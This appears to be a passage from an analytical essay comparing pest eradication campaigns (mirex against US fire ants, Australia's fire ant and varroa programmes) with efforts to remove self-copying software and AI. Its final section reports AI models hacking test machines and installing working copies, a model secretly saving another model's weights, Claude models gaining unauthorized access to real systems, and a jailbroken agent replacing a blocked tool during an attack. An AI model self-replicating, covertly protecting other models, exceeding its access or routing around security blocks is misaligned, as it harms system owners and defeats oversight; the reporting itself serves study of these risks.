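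USDA presented mirex as the solution, saying in 1963 that the bait didn't harm people, livestock, fish or wildlife and left no harmful residue in milk, meat or crops. Mirex did require far less poison per acre, but it hardly breaks down, and it accumulates in body fat. USDA's own monitoring in 1972 found it in 87 percent of 77 beef fat samples and in 88 to 100 percent of samples from various fish. In one laboratory test, a single particle of bait paralysed or killed 84 percent of the blue crabs, and in another it affected half the crabs. Mirex also appeared to cause cancer in mice and rats.

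The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, sued in August 1970 to stop USDA from using mirex. EPA then began proceedings to cancel mirex's registration, which was required to sell it legally as a pesticide. In March 1972, a scientific committee recommended that EPA keep the registration but restrict mirex's use. EPA followed this advice in May and June, and banned aerial treatment in coastal counties and near water or dense forest. The agency began public hearings in 1973.

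USDA announced that it would end the joint programme with the states in June 1975, though spraying continued in some states. In 1976 EPA reported finding mirex in the fat of 40 percent of the people it had sampled across the Southeast. By then Mississippi owned the only plant that made the poison. The state agreed with EPA to end the use of mirex by mid-1978, and the agency cancelled all the registrations that year.

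### Did the ban stop a workable campaign?

In 1975 USDA said that EPA's restrictions had forced it into a policy of "living with the ants" instead of eradicating them. The argument has some force, since the coastal counties became a refuge from which queens could fly inland. EPA also limited crews to one treatment per area, and none of the calculations above gives eradication after a single treatment.

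*The Use of Mirex in Control of the Imported Fire Ant* (Alley, 1973) gives the scientific case for keeping mirex bait. Most reports of harm came from laboratories rather than the field, and the alternatives, heptachlor and dieldrin, would cause serious problems too. Manufacturers also used mirex as a fire retardant in plastics, which could release far more of it than the bait did. Alley thought mirex was the best option available but wanted to limit it to seriously infested areas, which would have supported suppression rather than eradication.

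Quarles replied that USDA had abandoned eradication before EPA imposed any restrictions, and the dates support him. In 1965 the Comptroller General, who audits spending for Congress, called the programme's success doubtful. In 1967 the National Academy of Sciences judged eradication biologically and technically infeasible. In 1971 USDA said it had considered and rejected eradicating the ant from the 126 million infested acres, although it still believed eradication was technically possible. EPA first restricted aerial treatment in 1972. Quarles added that USDA had never asked his agency to lift the restrictions so that eradication could be completed.

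The evidence on residues included monitoring results from fish and cattle, contrary to the complaint that it came only from laboratories. The 1972 committee also noted considerable residues in animals that eat ants, which suggests that the residues came from the bait rather than from plastics.

The ban did take away a useful means of suppression, because mirex had been the only chemical registered for killing fire ants on farmland and no replacement was available until 1980. In 1979 the House of Representatives voted on whether to relax the ban on aerial spraying for a year. Opponents argued that mirex had made the invasion worse. The League of Conservation Voters claims in its *1979 Scorecard Vote* (1979) that the ant spread from 30 million to 230 million acres during the mirex years because the poison hurt its competitors more than it hurt the ant. That mechanism is plausible, since native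 ants eat newly mated fire ant queens, but the increase in acreage doesn't prove it. Carlson's results suggest that the ant would have spread across most of the South with or without mirex.

### Baits, flies and a disease

Finding another slow poison was difficult. Williams reports that USDA scientists tested 7,110 chemicals and preparations as baits between 1958 and 1981. A good poison had to kill fewer than 15 percent of the workers on the first day but more than 85 percent within two weeks, across a tenfold range of doses. By 1981, only mirex and *hydramethylnon*, sold as Amdro from 1980, had reached the market as baits.

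Landowners now scatter such baits over a whole lawn or pasture at least once a year and may treat troublesome mounds separately. Other baits contain *growth regulators*, which stop the queen from producing new workers, so the colony dwindles over several months as the old ones die. Drees considers this kind of suppression, unlike eradication, affordable and environmentally acceptable.

USDA has also released natural enemies from South America, where fire ants are a fifth to a tenth as dense as in the United States. Female phorid flies lay eggs inside the ants. The maggot moves into the ant's head, which falls off, and the adult fly crawls out through the mouth. Ants also stop foraging when the flies attack. The parasite *Thelohania* makes infected queens lay 90 percent fewer eggs.

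By 2008 the flies had spread over about 400,000 square miles and the disease over about 160,000, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Areawide Fire Ant Suppression Final Report*. Their measured effects are much smaller than those of bait. By the report's figures, a single fly species directly reduced ant numbers by 1 percent, not counting any effect on foraging, and the disease reduced populations of multi-queen colonies by an average of 33 percent.

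From 2001, researchers tried combining baits with the ants' natural enemies on pastures of about 300 acres in Florida, Texas, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Mississippi. They dropped a bait blend of hydramethylnon and a growth regulator from aircraft, and released flies and a disease that attack the ants. The blend achieved more than 90 percent control in all five states and lasted up to ten months before the land needed retreatment. Across the project, control stayed above 80 percent on 3,600 acres for four to five years.

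In one comparison, fire ant numbers stayed between 0 and 25 percent of their original level on land with both bait and natural enemies, and fluctuated more on land with bait alone. The enemies may therefore slow the ants' return, but the trials don't show that the enemies can replace the bait.

Later trials used bait more sparingly. At a cemetery in Durant, Oklahoma, researchers laid out pieces of hot dog and treated the ground only when fire ants found at least 35 percent of them. In May 2005 they found almost 70 percent. After three treatments over the next 13 months, hardly any fire ants remained. Managers of a golf course in Texas could choose programmes costing from $300 to $2,000, depending on how many ants they would tolerate.

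### What the ant costs

The USDA Agricultural Research Service estimates that fire ants cost $5.65 billion a year in damage, medical care and control, based on then unpublished work by the economist Curtis Lard and colleagues. Households bear about 65 percent of this cost, and agriculture less than 8 percent. Aubuchon and Vander Meer (2008) report that 30 to 60 percent of people in infested areas are stung each year.

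The total amounts to $58 a year for each of the 97 million people living with the ant. It includes $845 million for California, assuming that the ant affects 15 million people there, although infestations in the state are limited. Without California, the total is $4.8 billion. The same report projects that areawide control could save $2.35 billion a year, but it applies the same saving, about 42 percent, to every state and sector. The trials measured ants in pastures and parks, not medical bills or home repairs.

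Even so, the ant is clearly expensive. Over the 320 million acres that the report counts as infested, it costs about $18 an acre a year, compared with $1.50 for the spongy moth in Sharov and Liebhold's model. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the present value of that cost is about $440 an acre. With Drees's assumptions, an area of this size would need 13 treatments, which together would cost about $150 an acre, or $48 billion for the whole area. Eradication would cost less than the damage it would prevent, so by the break-even rule the country should, on paper, eradicate its fire ants.

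Eradication is too unlikely to succeed to justify the expense. If the attempt could only succeed completely or achieve nothing, it would need about a one-in-three chance of success to be worth the money. Crews would have to bait every infested garden, riverbank and field in the South 13 times within a few years, but they can't legally apply the baits to water or, in most cases, to food crops. Drees knew of no documented case of a programme eradicating imported fire ants, even from a small area.

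### Has the quarantine slowed the ant?

The federal quarantine took effect on 6 May 1958. Businesses that ship nursery plants, turf, hay, soil or similar goods out of a quarantined county must have them inspected and treated (Texas A&M AgriLife Extension Service, 2011). State quarantines cover some of the same goods. These rules do not stop queens from flying across county lines or landing on trucks.

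In 1963 USDA claimed that the quarantine had already prevented long-distance spread through commerce. *Imported Fire Ants*, a later history of the invasion, credits federal rules and the climate with slowing the ant considerably. Jouvenaz attributes the slowdown to the ant's approach to its ecological limits in the Southeast. Estimates of the infested area help in judging between these explanations:

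| Year | Infested area (million acres) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 26 | House Committee on Agriculture |
| 1971 | 126 | House Committee on Agriculture |
| 1978 | 230 | League of Conservation Voters |
| 1989 | 270 | Los Angeles Times |
| About 2008 | 320 | USDA Agricultural Research Service |

The University of Tennessee gives a still higher figure, 367 million acres. These estimates probably don't all count infested land the same way, so only the broad pattern is reliable. The ant gained roughly 10 million acres a year in the first two decades of the quarantine, and 3 million a year after that. The quarantine was in force throughout, so it can't by itself explain the slowdown. A shortage of new land warm and wet enough for the ant fits the timing better.

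The quarantine may have achieved more in the West, where dry land blocks natural spread and the ant depends on people to carry it. Jouvenaz dates the accidental introductions into Arizona and California to the 1980s, about three decades after the quarantine began. Nobody knows how much sooner the ant would have arrived without it. At $58 a person, each year that inspectors keep the ant out of a western district of a million people saves up to $58 million.

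No county has ever left the quarantine list, according to Drees. But some with small, isolated infestations have stayed off it because crews treated the ants early. He recommends baiting all the infested land two to four times a year for two or three years, then searching for surviving ants for two more years. If the crew finds a single fire ant in that time, it has to resume treatment and extend the search.

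## Australia's decisions on fire ants and varroa mites

In July 2023 Australia's agriculture ministers endorsed a new plan to eradicate the red imported fire ant, after 22 years of trying. Two months later, governments and farm industries gave up on eradicating the varroa mite, a parasite of honeybees, after only 15 months. The fire ant campaign is now in its 26th year, and its official goal is still an Australia free of the ant by 2032. (Dollar amounts in this section are Australian.)

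### Fire ants in Brisbane, 2001 to 2021

Officials identified the red imported fire ant in Brisbane in February 2001. It had probably been there since 1992, according to the independent *National Red Imported Fire Ant Eradication Program Strategic Review* (Scott-Orr, Gruber and Zacharin, 2021), written for the programme's steering committee. The federal, state and territory governments agreed to share the cost of eradicating the ant, and Queensland runs the campaign.

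Crews may have come close to eradicating the ants in the first two years. Ron Glanville, a former chief veterinary officer of Queensland, argues that they had reduced the ants to a very low density by 2003, but that governments then withdrew funding too early and the ants recovered. His view appears in *Chapter 2* of the Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee's 2024 report on the fire ant response. He was judging with hindsight, but his account fits the warning that removing the last few percent of a population can cost as much as removing all the rest.

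Australia has done better against small incursions. In The Queenslander's *‘Super pest’ fire ant nest found in logistics warehouse* (2026), the news agency AAP reports that authorities eradicated fire ants found at Port Botany in Sydney in 2014. HeadTopics' *Multiple-queen fire ant colony found in Auburn as NSW scales up response*, a news summary, reports seven eradicated incursions outside the main infestation, all linked to ports and airports. New Zealand has eliminated three, at Auckland airport in 2001, in Napier in 2004 and at nearby Whirinaki in 2006. All three were very small when inspectors found them, whereas the Brisbane ants had been spreading for about nine years.

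The Invasive Species Council's *Independent review of the national red imported fire ant eradication program* (2016) notes that a panel appointed by the agriculture ministers found a "compelling case" that year for continuing to eradicate fire ants around Brisbane. Governments had spent $367 million by 2017, when they approved another $411.4 million for a ten-year plan. But planning and funding took so long that large-scale treatment didn't begin in earnest until 2018, three years after staff had mapped the infestation. By then the ants had spread beyond the planned treatment area of 480,000 hectares. The control area had grown to 750,000 hectares by 2021.

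The plan also left Brisbane until last. Crews started on farmland in the west and were to work eastwards. In the city, they treated individual nests as residents reported them. Ant numbers in Brisbane rose, and the public sent in up to 7,000 reports in the first half of 2021, twice as many as two years earlier.

### Choosing between eradication and containment

Scott-Orr and her colleagues concluded in 2021 that the programme was slowing the ants significantly but could neither eradicate nor contain them within its budget. They put three options to the governments, with rough yearly costs:

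| Option | National programme | Queensland government and others | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain, suppress and eradicate | $200–300 million | $100–250 million | No fire ants in south-east Queensland by 2032 |
| Contain and suppress | $150–250 million | $150–350 million or more | Ants stay within south-east Queensland |
| Wind down the national programme | None given | Up to $2 billion, mostly damage | Ants spread nationwide |

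They recommended trying to eradicate the ants, because containment and its costs would go on forever. On their figures, eradication would cost $300 million to $550 million a year in total, and containment $300 million to $600 million or more. An attempt that costs no more each year than containment is worth making even with a small chance of success, provided governments can fall back on containment if it fails.

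The result depends heavily on the estimated cost of containment, however. Suppose containment really cost $200 million a year, while eradication cost $425 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the extra spending would have a present value of about $1.8 billion. Success would save about $3.4 billion in later containment costs, so the attempt would need at least a 54 percent chance of success. (This leaves out damage by ants inside the contained area, which would favour eradication.)

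The federal agriculture department later told the Senate inquiry that the reviewers' figure of $200–300 million "was not a fully costed budget". Ministers approved $593 million over four years, or about $148 million a year. That brought total government commitments since 2001 to $1.28 billion.

Under the new plan, crews treat the outer edge of the infestation first and work inwards, and inspectors try to keep people from carrying ants out. Professional Pest Manager's *Update on the National Fire Ant Eradication Program* reports a target of 12,000 compliance audits a year, with penalties of up to $470,000 or three years in prison for the worst offences. A separate Queensland taskforce suppresses ants in heavily infested areas, and the Queensland Government says it has put $61 million into this work. Containment is therefore a stage of the eradication campaign, whereas the goal of the American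 spongy moth programme is to slow the spread.

### Does the money only slow the ants down?

Critics can point to the infestation's growth, by one count from about 600,000 to 850,000 hectares, while governments debated what to do after the 2021 review. Some people who wrote to the Senate inquiry objected to "simply pouring more public money" into a programme without clearly evaluating its past performance. One witness said auditors had complained in 2013 that the programme didn't report against specific, measurable targets. In November 2025 a petition to Queensland's parliament called for urgent reform, and the state's minister defended the plan in a reply published by the Queensland Government (2025).

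The federal Department of Agriculture says in its *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews* that the programme has slowed the ant's spread to about 4.9 kilometres a year, compared with 48 in the United States and 80 in China. It adds that the 2021 reviewers still considered eradication technically possible.

The comparison with the United States probably overstates how much the programme has slowed the ants. Scott-Orr and her colleagues base the 48 kilometres on a 1978 study of Texas. Allen estimated that the ants spread one to three miles (1.6 to 4.8 kilometres) a year in the United States between 1932 and 1950, before the federal campaign began. That is about as fast as they now spread in Queensland under treatment. Speeds vary with climate and with how much soil and nursery stock people move, so neither figure shows how fast the ants would have spread in Queensland without treatment.

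Even if the programme has only slowed the ants, it may have been worth the money. In 2017 governments expected that, without eradication, the ants would cost $2 billion a year by 2030. Delaying that damage by two years would save nearly $4 billion, more than all the money committed since 2001, even with 4 percent interest added. But the $2 billion estimate is for ants that have spread widely across the country, and damage would build up gradually, so a short delay could save much less. The same argument also supports slowing the spread as much as it supports eradication. To justify eradication, the government has to show that it is better than permanent containment, not only that it costs less than the damage from an uncontrolled invasion.

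GHD, a consulting firm, examined the new plan's first two years for the Queensland government. Its *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026) found that the programme has no full business case. It rated confidence in delivery "Amber", meaning that success appears feasible but significant problems need attention. The review's terms of reference excluded the technical feasibility of eradication, its costs and benefits, and the alternatives to it, so the rating doesn't establish whether eradication is the right aim.

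GHD found that treatment was behind schedule. In 2024–25 crews treated 577,289 hectares, 71 percent of the target, but spent slightly more than the treatment budget. Each hectare cost about $155 instead of the planned $109. At that price, reaching the target would have cost another $37 million.

The programme has also cut the number of treatment rounds from six to four, based on models of how well the bait works. Whether four rounds are enough depends heavily on those models being right. If each round killed 90 percent of the nests, four rounds would leave a hundred times as many survivors as six, but four would be more than enough if each round killed 99.9 percent and crews reached every nest.

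By August 2026 crews were moving from the edges of the infestation into its dense core, according to *Australia is finally beating fire ants* (Pianta, 2026). Reece Pianta, advocacy director of the Invasive Species Council, a campaign group, calls this proof that the strategy is working. It shows that crews have moved on to the next stage of the plan, but proof that eradication is working would require falling ant numbers and long searches that find no ants. Pianta also cites an independent review that found the programme on track in 2025. If he means GHD's review from late that year, "on track" is a generous reading of its Amber rating.

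Pianta is campaigning for more money because the current plan ends in 2027. In *Red imported fire ants in Australia* (2024), the Senate Rural and Regional Affairs and Transport References Committee had already recommended uninterrupted funding and asked governments to check whether current funding is enough to eradicate the ant by 2032.

Fire ants are still arriving from abroad. A chronology by the National Fire Ant Eradication Program (2023) lists a new incursion from the United States at the Port of Brisbane in 2021. In October 2026 authorities announced a nest at a freight terminal in Enfield, in Sydney. Genetic tests indicated that it was unrelated to the Queensland ants. In November they found a larger infestation at Auburn, in western Sydney, which experts think has a different source from the Enfield nest. The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced*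 (2026) reports that the Auburn infestation includes a colony with several queens, the first found in New South Wales, and that it may have been there for a year. The state plans to eradicate it. Even if Queensland's infestation disappeared, Australia would have to keep searching its ports and freight yards.

### How the varroa campaign ended

Varroa mites weaken honeybees and spread viruses that can kill them. Australia was the last continent without the mites until June 2022, when they turned up in hives that officials kept at the Port of Newcastle, north of Sydney, to detect new pests. The response cost $132 million and destroyed 30,000 hives, according to FreshPlaza's *Australia’s varroa mite focus group shifts from ‘eradication’ to ‘management’ program*.

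For more than a year the known infestation stayed within about 10,000 square kilometres around Newcastle. The Northern Daily Leader's *Australia stuck with varroa mite after giving up on eradication* says people believed until June 2023 that Australia still had a chance of eradicating the mite. In the weeks before the final decision, inspectors found mites near Kempsey, farther up the coast, and in the Riverina, hundreds of kilometres inland.

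Governments and plant industries had agreed in advance how to respond to such a pest, in a contract called the Emergency Plant Pest Response Deed. Its signatories pay for an eradication campaign if they judge that eradication is technically feasible and worth the cost. A Consultative Committee on Emergency Plant Pests assesses the evidence and advises the National Management Group, which decides. For varroa, this group consisted of the federal government, all the states and 16 industry partners, according to the New South Wales Department of Primary Industries' *Varroa frequently asked questions*.

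The group met on 19 September 2023 to consider the committee's recommendation. Members looked at "the latest scientific data and advice" before deciding, according to the NSW Government's *National industries and governments decide to transition the Varroa mite program* (2023). The beekeepers' industry council, AHBIC (2023), reports that governments and industries agreed unanimously to stop, 455 days into the response.

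The official announcement, the Department of Agriculture's *Varroa destructor* (2023), gives "technical grounds" as the reason. In terms of the break-even formula, the members had concluded that the chance of success was too low to justify an attempt. They could reach that conclusion without putting a value on honey or pollination, or comparing the cost of eradicating the mite with the cost of living with it.

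The group approved an interim strategy to limit the varroa mite's effects and slow its spread, and NSW DPI began to carry it out the next day (NSW DPI 2023). In February 2024 the group approved a national plan for the "transition to management", the period in which beekeepers and growers learn to live with the pest.

That plan funded training and support for beekeepers, and a coordinator to help farmers arrange pollination, according to the NSW Government's *NSW welcomes new national Varroa Mite management plan and funding*. Some smaller industries had relied on wild bees and never hired hives. James Dorey, a bee researcher quoted in *Australia gives up fight to eradicate bee-killing parasite* (2023), warned that farmers might no longer count on feral honeybees to pollinate their crops for free. Registered commercial beekeepers also received compensation for destroyed hives, bees and equipment,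 according to The Farmer (2023).

### Why one campaign stopped and the other continued

The two campaigns differed more in how easily crews could find and kill the pest, and in who paid and voted, than in the size of the infested area. The million hectares (10,000 square kilometres) around Newcastle are not much more than the fire ants occupy, so area doesn't explain the difference.

| | Fire ants | Varroa mites |
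|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2001, after about nine years | June 2022, in surveillance hives |
| How people find them | Mounds and stings, detection dogs, aerial images | Inspecting hives |
| Main tool | Poison bait | Destroying hives |
| Who pays and votes | Governments | Governments and industries |
| Who advises on stopping | Committees set up for this programme | A standing committee for plant pests |
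| Length of the campaign | More than 25 years, still running | 15 months |

A resident can see a fire ant mound or feel a sting and report it, but someone has to open and test a hive to find varroa mites. Feral colonies are much harder to check because nobody keeps a register of them. People also transport hives to pollinate crops, so one missed infestation can reach another region overnight.

The tools also affect whether people cooperate. Fire ant bait doesn't destroy a farmer's crop, although GHD found widespread mistrust and misinformation about the chemicals. A beekeeper who reports mites can lose every hive. Compensation reduces that loss, but someone who expects to lose a business still has a reason to report late or move hives without permission. Managers can therefore rely less on compliance when a campaign depends more on destroying what people own.

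Australia also had an established alternative to eradicating the mite, since beekeepers in most other countries already manage it in their hives. Scott-Orr and colleagues put the cost of uncontrolled fire ant spread at up to $2 billion a year, and Pianta cites modelling by the Australia Institute, a think tank, that puts the cost of an established population at over $2 billion a year. Governments therefore had more reason to keep trying to eradicate the ants, even if the odds of success were similar.

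The funding rules probably mattered as well. The industries with a vote on varroa shared the cost of the campaign, which would grow if it continued without success, and some of their members were losing hives. Fire ants fall outside the plant pest deed, and under the arrangements for them only governments pay and vote, though industry groups can attend as non-voting members. GHD's interviews and workshops found a clear preference for eradication over long-term management, but attendance was voluntary and sometimes low. Most of the people consulted outside government were also not being asked to pay directly for eradication.

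The governments that do pay have mixed incentives. New South Wales used to contribute more than any other state except Queensland, yet all the money went to Queensland. Scott-Orr told the Senate inquiry that this was hard to justify to the state's treasury. South Australia warned that its support had limits, particularly if the ants spread. These states benefit as long as the ants stay in Queensland, even if eradication fails, so containment could suit them nearly as well as eradication.

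The fire ant programme now has a procedure for abandoning eradication. The 2023 plan contains "risk triggers" that would show eradication was no longer technically feasible, and a Contingency Options Planning Group prepares for a switch to containment or management. But the full plan is confidential, so the public can't check whether the programme has reached a trigger. GHD found the thresholds unclear and rated fixing them as critical. The risk oversight committee was supposed to meet quarterly, but had held only two formal meetings since it began in early 2024.

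If a limit is vague, a campaign can easily pass it without changing course. In 2021 Scott-Orr and her colleagues wrote that if fire ants moved out of south-east Queensland, all hope of eradication would be "lost forever". According to HeadTopics, a member of the public found five nests at South Murwillumbah in 2023, 13 kilometres inside New South Wales. The campaign continued, which was reasonable because five nests are an isolated colony that crews can treat. But Scott-Orr and her colleagues had not specified how many nests, or how far away, would count as moving out.

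Political pressure can favour either continuing or stopping. Governments can't recover money already spent, so only future costs and the chance of success should matter, but many people find Pianta's argument that stopping now would "squander decades of investment" persuasive. If Glanville is right about 2003, governments can also stop too soon, when few ants remain and the problem no longer looks urgent. With varroa, governments had a shorter campaign to defend and a clearer procedure for ending it. The technical case for stopping was also stronger, so we can't tell from the two decisions how much the procedure contributed.

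GHD has recommended a proper business case for the next fire ant plan, which would start in 2027. The business case could compare eradication with permanent containment, a comparison that GHD's terms of reference left out.

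## Self-copying software and AI: what is known about spread and removal

Australia's beekeepers have to live with a mite that still harms their bees. The Conficker worm, a self-copying program, began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Unlike the mite, it did little harm once defenders had contained it, which took them only months, but it was still on nearly a million machines six years later.

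### How defenders disarmed Conficker without removing it

The Conficker worm used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had only just patched. In January 2009 a third of all machines still lacked the patch, and the worm spread very quickly. The infected machines formed a *botnet*, a network of computers that somebody else controls remotely.

Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated internet addresses for instructions. The worm's makers could reach the botnet by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block them all. In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus firms, researchers and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do so. Researchers had worked out how the worm generated its addresses, so the group could block them before the makers registered them.

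The group mostly kept the makers away from their botnet, but twice in March it failed to block them, and they updated part of the botnet to a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between machines. In April the makers used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. They eventually abandoned the botnet.

The group suppressed the damage but didn't contain the worm, because Conficker didn't need instructions to copy itself. Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, almost two years after the group formed, when the worm ran out of vulnerable computers.

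Defenders could also count infected machines, because those machines kept contacting the addresses that defenders had seized. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used these records to follow the worm in 62 countries until September 2014. After the peak, infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. That rate was 37 percent in the median country, about 23 percent in the slowest and over 50 percent in the fastest.

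At the median rate, the number of infected machines halves about every 18 months, so a million machines would take about 30 years to fall to one. The rate fits an earlier count in *Headless Conficker worm* (2011), which reports that more than five million computers were still infected in January 2011. If five million machines declined by 37 percent a year, about 900,000 would be left by September 2014.

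### Why the clean-up was so slow

By late 2011 six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to clean up infected computers. They typically collected lists of infected machines, had internet providers notify the owners, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than elsewhere. With so few programmes to compare, they could have missed a modest effect, but they should have seen a large one.

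Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to internet providers. The providers may not have acted on it, because the worm no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the study provides little evidence about how well a determined campaign would work against a program that was still doing harm. But it does suggest that people can become less willing to remove an invader once it has been disarmed.

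Among the providers that did act, two North American companies said that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others caught the worm again soon after a clean-up. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected, so the owners of infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade. Automatic updates would have reached some of these machines, but Conficker switched updates off.

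Computers still infected with Conficker remained a risk because they were evidently open to other infections. GameoverZeus was a newer and more dangerous botnet, and 15 percent of the internet addresses where it appeared over six weeks in 2014 were also in the Conficker records. Several computers can share an address, which may inflate the figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gave 6 percent.

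Defenders could seize the addresses Conficker depended on, but they can't count on that advantage against other programs. Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019, has no such weak point because each infected device stores the program, passes it on and exchanges messages with other infected devices. In late 2023 somebody, possibly the makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update designed to remove it.

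In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day nearly two years after a removal order was sent to the whole network. An earlier team counted about 17,000 a day in 2022 but used different methods, so the two figures don't give a reliable rate of decline. They do show that enough infected devices remained to keep infecting new ones, much as a few missed fire ant nests can repopulate a cleared field.

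### What a copy of an AI system needs

The Conficker worm and the Mozi botnet follow instructions their makers wrote. Replicating AI would also copy itself without authorization, but it could work out how to deal with an unfamiliar machine on its own. Cutting it off from its makers might therefore have no effect. However, each copy would need much more computing power than a worm does.

Each copy of a self-copying AI needs a model and a harness to work. The model consists mainly of its *weights*, the numbers that developers adjust in training, which can fill a very large file. A copy either includes the weights or connects over the internet to a *hosted model*, which runs on computers that a company controls. The *harness* is ordinary software that lets the model run commands and use tools, and it is easy to copy.

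If the copy carries its own weights, it needs computing power to run them, and the largest models have to run in data centres. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well small models could run without one, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The researchers ran one of Google's freely available models on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model was too large for the memory of any single box, and it ran slowly.

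A hijacked fleet of such devices would have little computing power for its size. According to volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report on the same study, Anthropic estimates that a fleet the size of one existing botnet could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. Together they would have at most the power of about 40 H100s, a chip that data centres use for AI, so more than 3,000 copies would share the equivalent of each chip.

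To get anything better, a copy needs money or stolen access. Criminals already steal access to AI models and cloud computing. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports findings by Google and its security firm Mandiant on thefts in 2026 that cost victims more than $100,000 a day. In the worst cases, losses reached $1 million before cleanup, which would take ten days at $100,000 a day. Access on this scale is valuable, but victims eventually notice the charges.

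Finally, a copy has to go unnoticed until it has made another. In Anthropic's tests, a small model took 28 to 51 hours just to get a model running on a new device, and a larger one took 71 to 150. At those speeds, a defender who found every new copy within a day would stop the population from growing.

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed how a population of "rogue" AI agents might meet these needs. It considered agents that earn money, for instance through online fraud, use it to buy computing power, and hide in many places at once. METR's researchers disagreed about how large such a population could become. Nobody had yet shown an AI system breaking into a computer and starting a working copy there, so the disagreement was about a possible future capability.

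Researchers have since demonstrated a simple version of that capability. The work on household devices also suggests a way for AI to multiply without earning money, but it makes scale harder to judge, because a population of 133,000 seems very large when measured in copies and very small when measured in chips.

### Copying in tests

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether models could break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies there. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that this was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous AI self-replication. The summary of Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives these success rates:

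| Model in control | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (hosted) | Qwen (open) | up to 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | Qwen (open) | up to 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Qwen (open) | up to 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | Qwen (open) | 6–19% |

Qwen is a family of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The hosted models installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights stayed with the companies that run them. The new Qwen copy could then repeat the process against another machine. The best result in the table therefore measures how well Claude can spread a different and probably weaker model.

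The success rates had risen quickly. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that a year earlier the best success rate was 6 percent for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's.

Other experts doubted that the result would carry over to real networks. The researchers had told the models to replicate, given them tools and pointed them at computers full of known flaws. The Qwen weights in one version of the test took up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Jeff Watkins, an AI officer at a consultancy, told Live Science that the most powerful models need too many resources to replicate.

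Anthropic's study, published on 12 October 2026, partly answers the objection about size. It focused on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (individual weights), whereas some of the largest models are thought to have more than 5 trillion. The small models could do many of the steps separately but couldn't carry them out in sequence. Among the open models, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials.

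Anthropic expects small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Small models also got better at one step, setting up a working model on a new device, when they could use notes from earlier copies. Their success rate at this step rose from 45 percent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 percent in later ones. Insects can also adapt to new places, but far more slowly.

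Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The target machines had no login protection, the researchers' own software launched the models, and the models had instructions to spread. He is right that such a test can't show how often a model would get into protected devices. But the missing login is partly realistic, because some cheap TV boxes are sold with an unprotected way in, and criminals have already built a botnet from them. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic stressed it had not shown a rogue AI spreading across real household devices.

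In these tests, the models made copies because people told them to. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment without such an instruction. A model doing an ordinary task read documents describing its relationship with another model, and in some cases it secretly saved that model's weights to a different server. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, said the prompt had not mentioned protecting the other model. Running a copy would take much more than saving a file, and research from Google DeepMind suggests that earlier signs of self-preservation came largely from the wording of prompts.

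### Incidents outside tests

None of the following incidents is a confirmed case of replicating AI, but some involved other abilities it would need. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. It does not describe a spreading population of models.

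Google's investigators found a server where criminals ran software that finds flaws, writes attacks and launches them without supervision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes a separate campaign in which an AI agent spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications company and 13 organizations that used its data centre. When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. A human operator chose the targets and occasionally checked in with messages such as "Go on".

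Neither report mentions an AI system setting up copies of itself. But both weaken one argument for complacency, that AI systems can break into only those computers that researchers have prepared. The reports may not mention copying because it is still too hard, or because a criminal who can run an agent from one server has little reason to spread copies. Copies could also be a liability if someone else found and studied them.

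### Hosted and openly released models

If every copy depends on a model that one company hosts, the company can stop them all without finding the computers they run on. It can close the accounts the copies use or, as a last resort, switch the model off for everyone. The harnesses would remain on the infected machines, as Conficker did, but would have no model to run them. Cutting off access to the model would work better than the Conficker blockade did, because Conficker could still copy itself after losing contact with its makers.

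The company has to recognise which accounts belong to the copies, and criminals resell stolen access through services that make its use harder to trace. Switching the model off for everyone avoids that problem but interrupts service for every legitimate customer. An attacker can also avoid depending on one company. The software on the server Google found was linked to several models, some in the cloud and some running locally, so it might have survived the loss of any one of them.

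Palisade's test points to a more serious gap. Claude installed Qwen, so the Qwen copies could have carried on, outside Anthropic's control, even if Anthropic had then cut off Claude. A provider would also be unable to cut off copies of its own hosted model if somebody stole the weights and ran them elsewhere.
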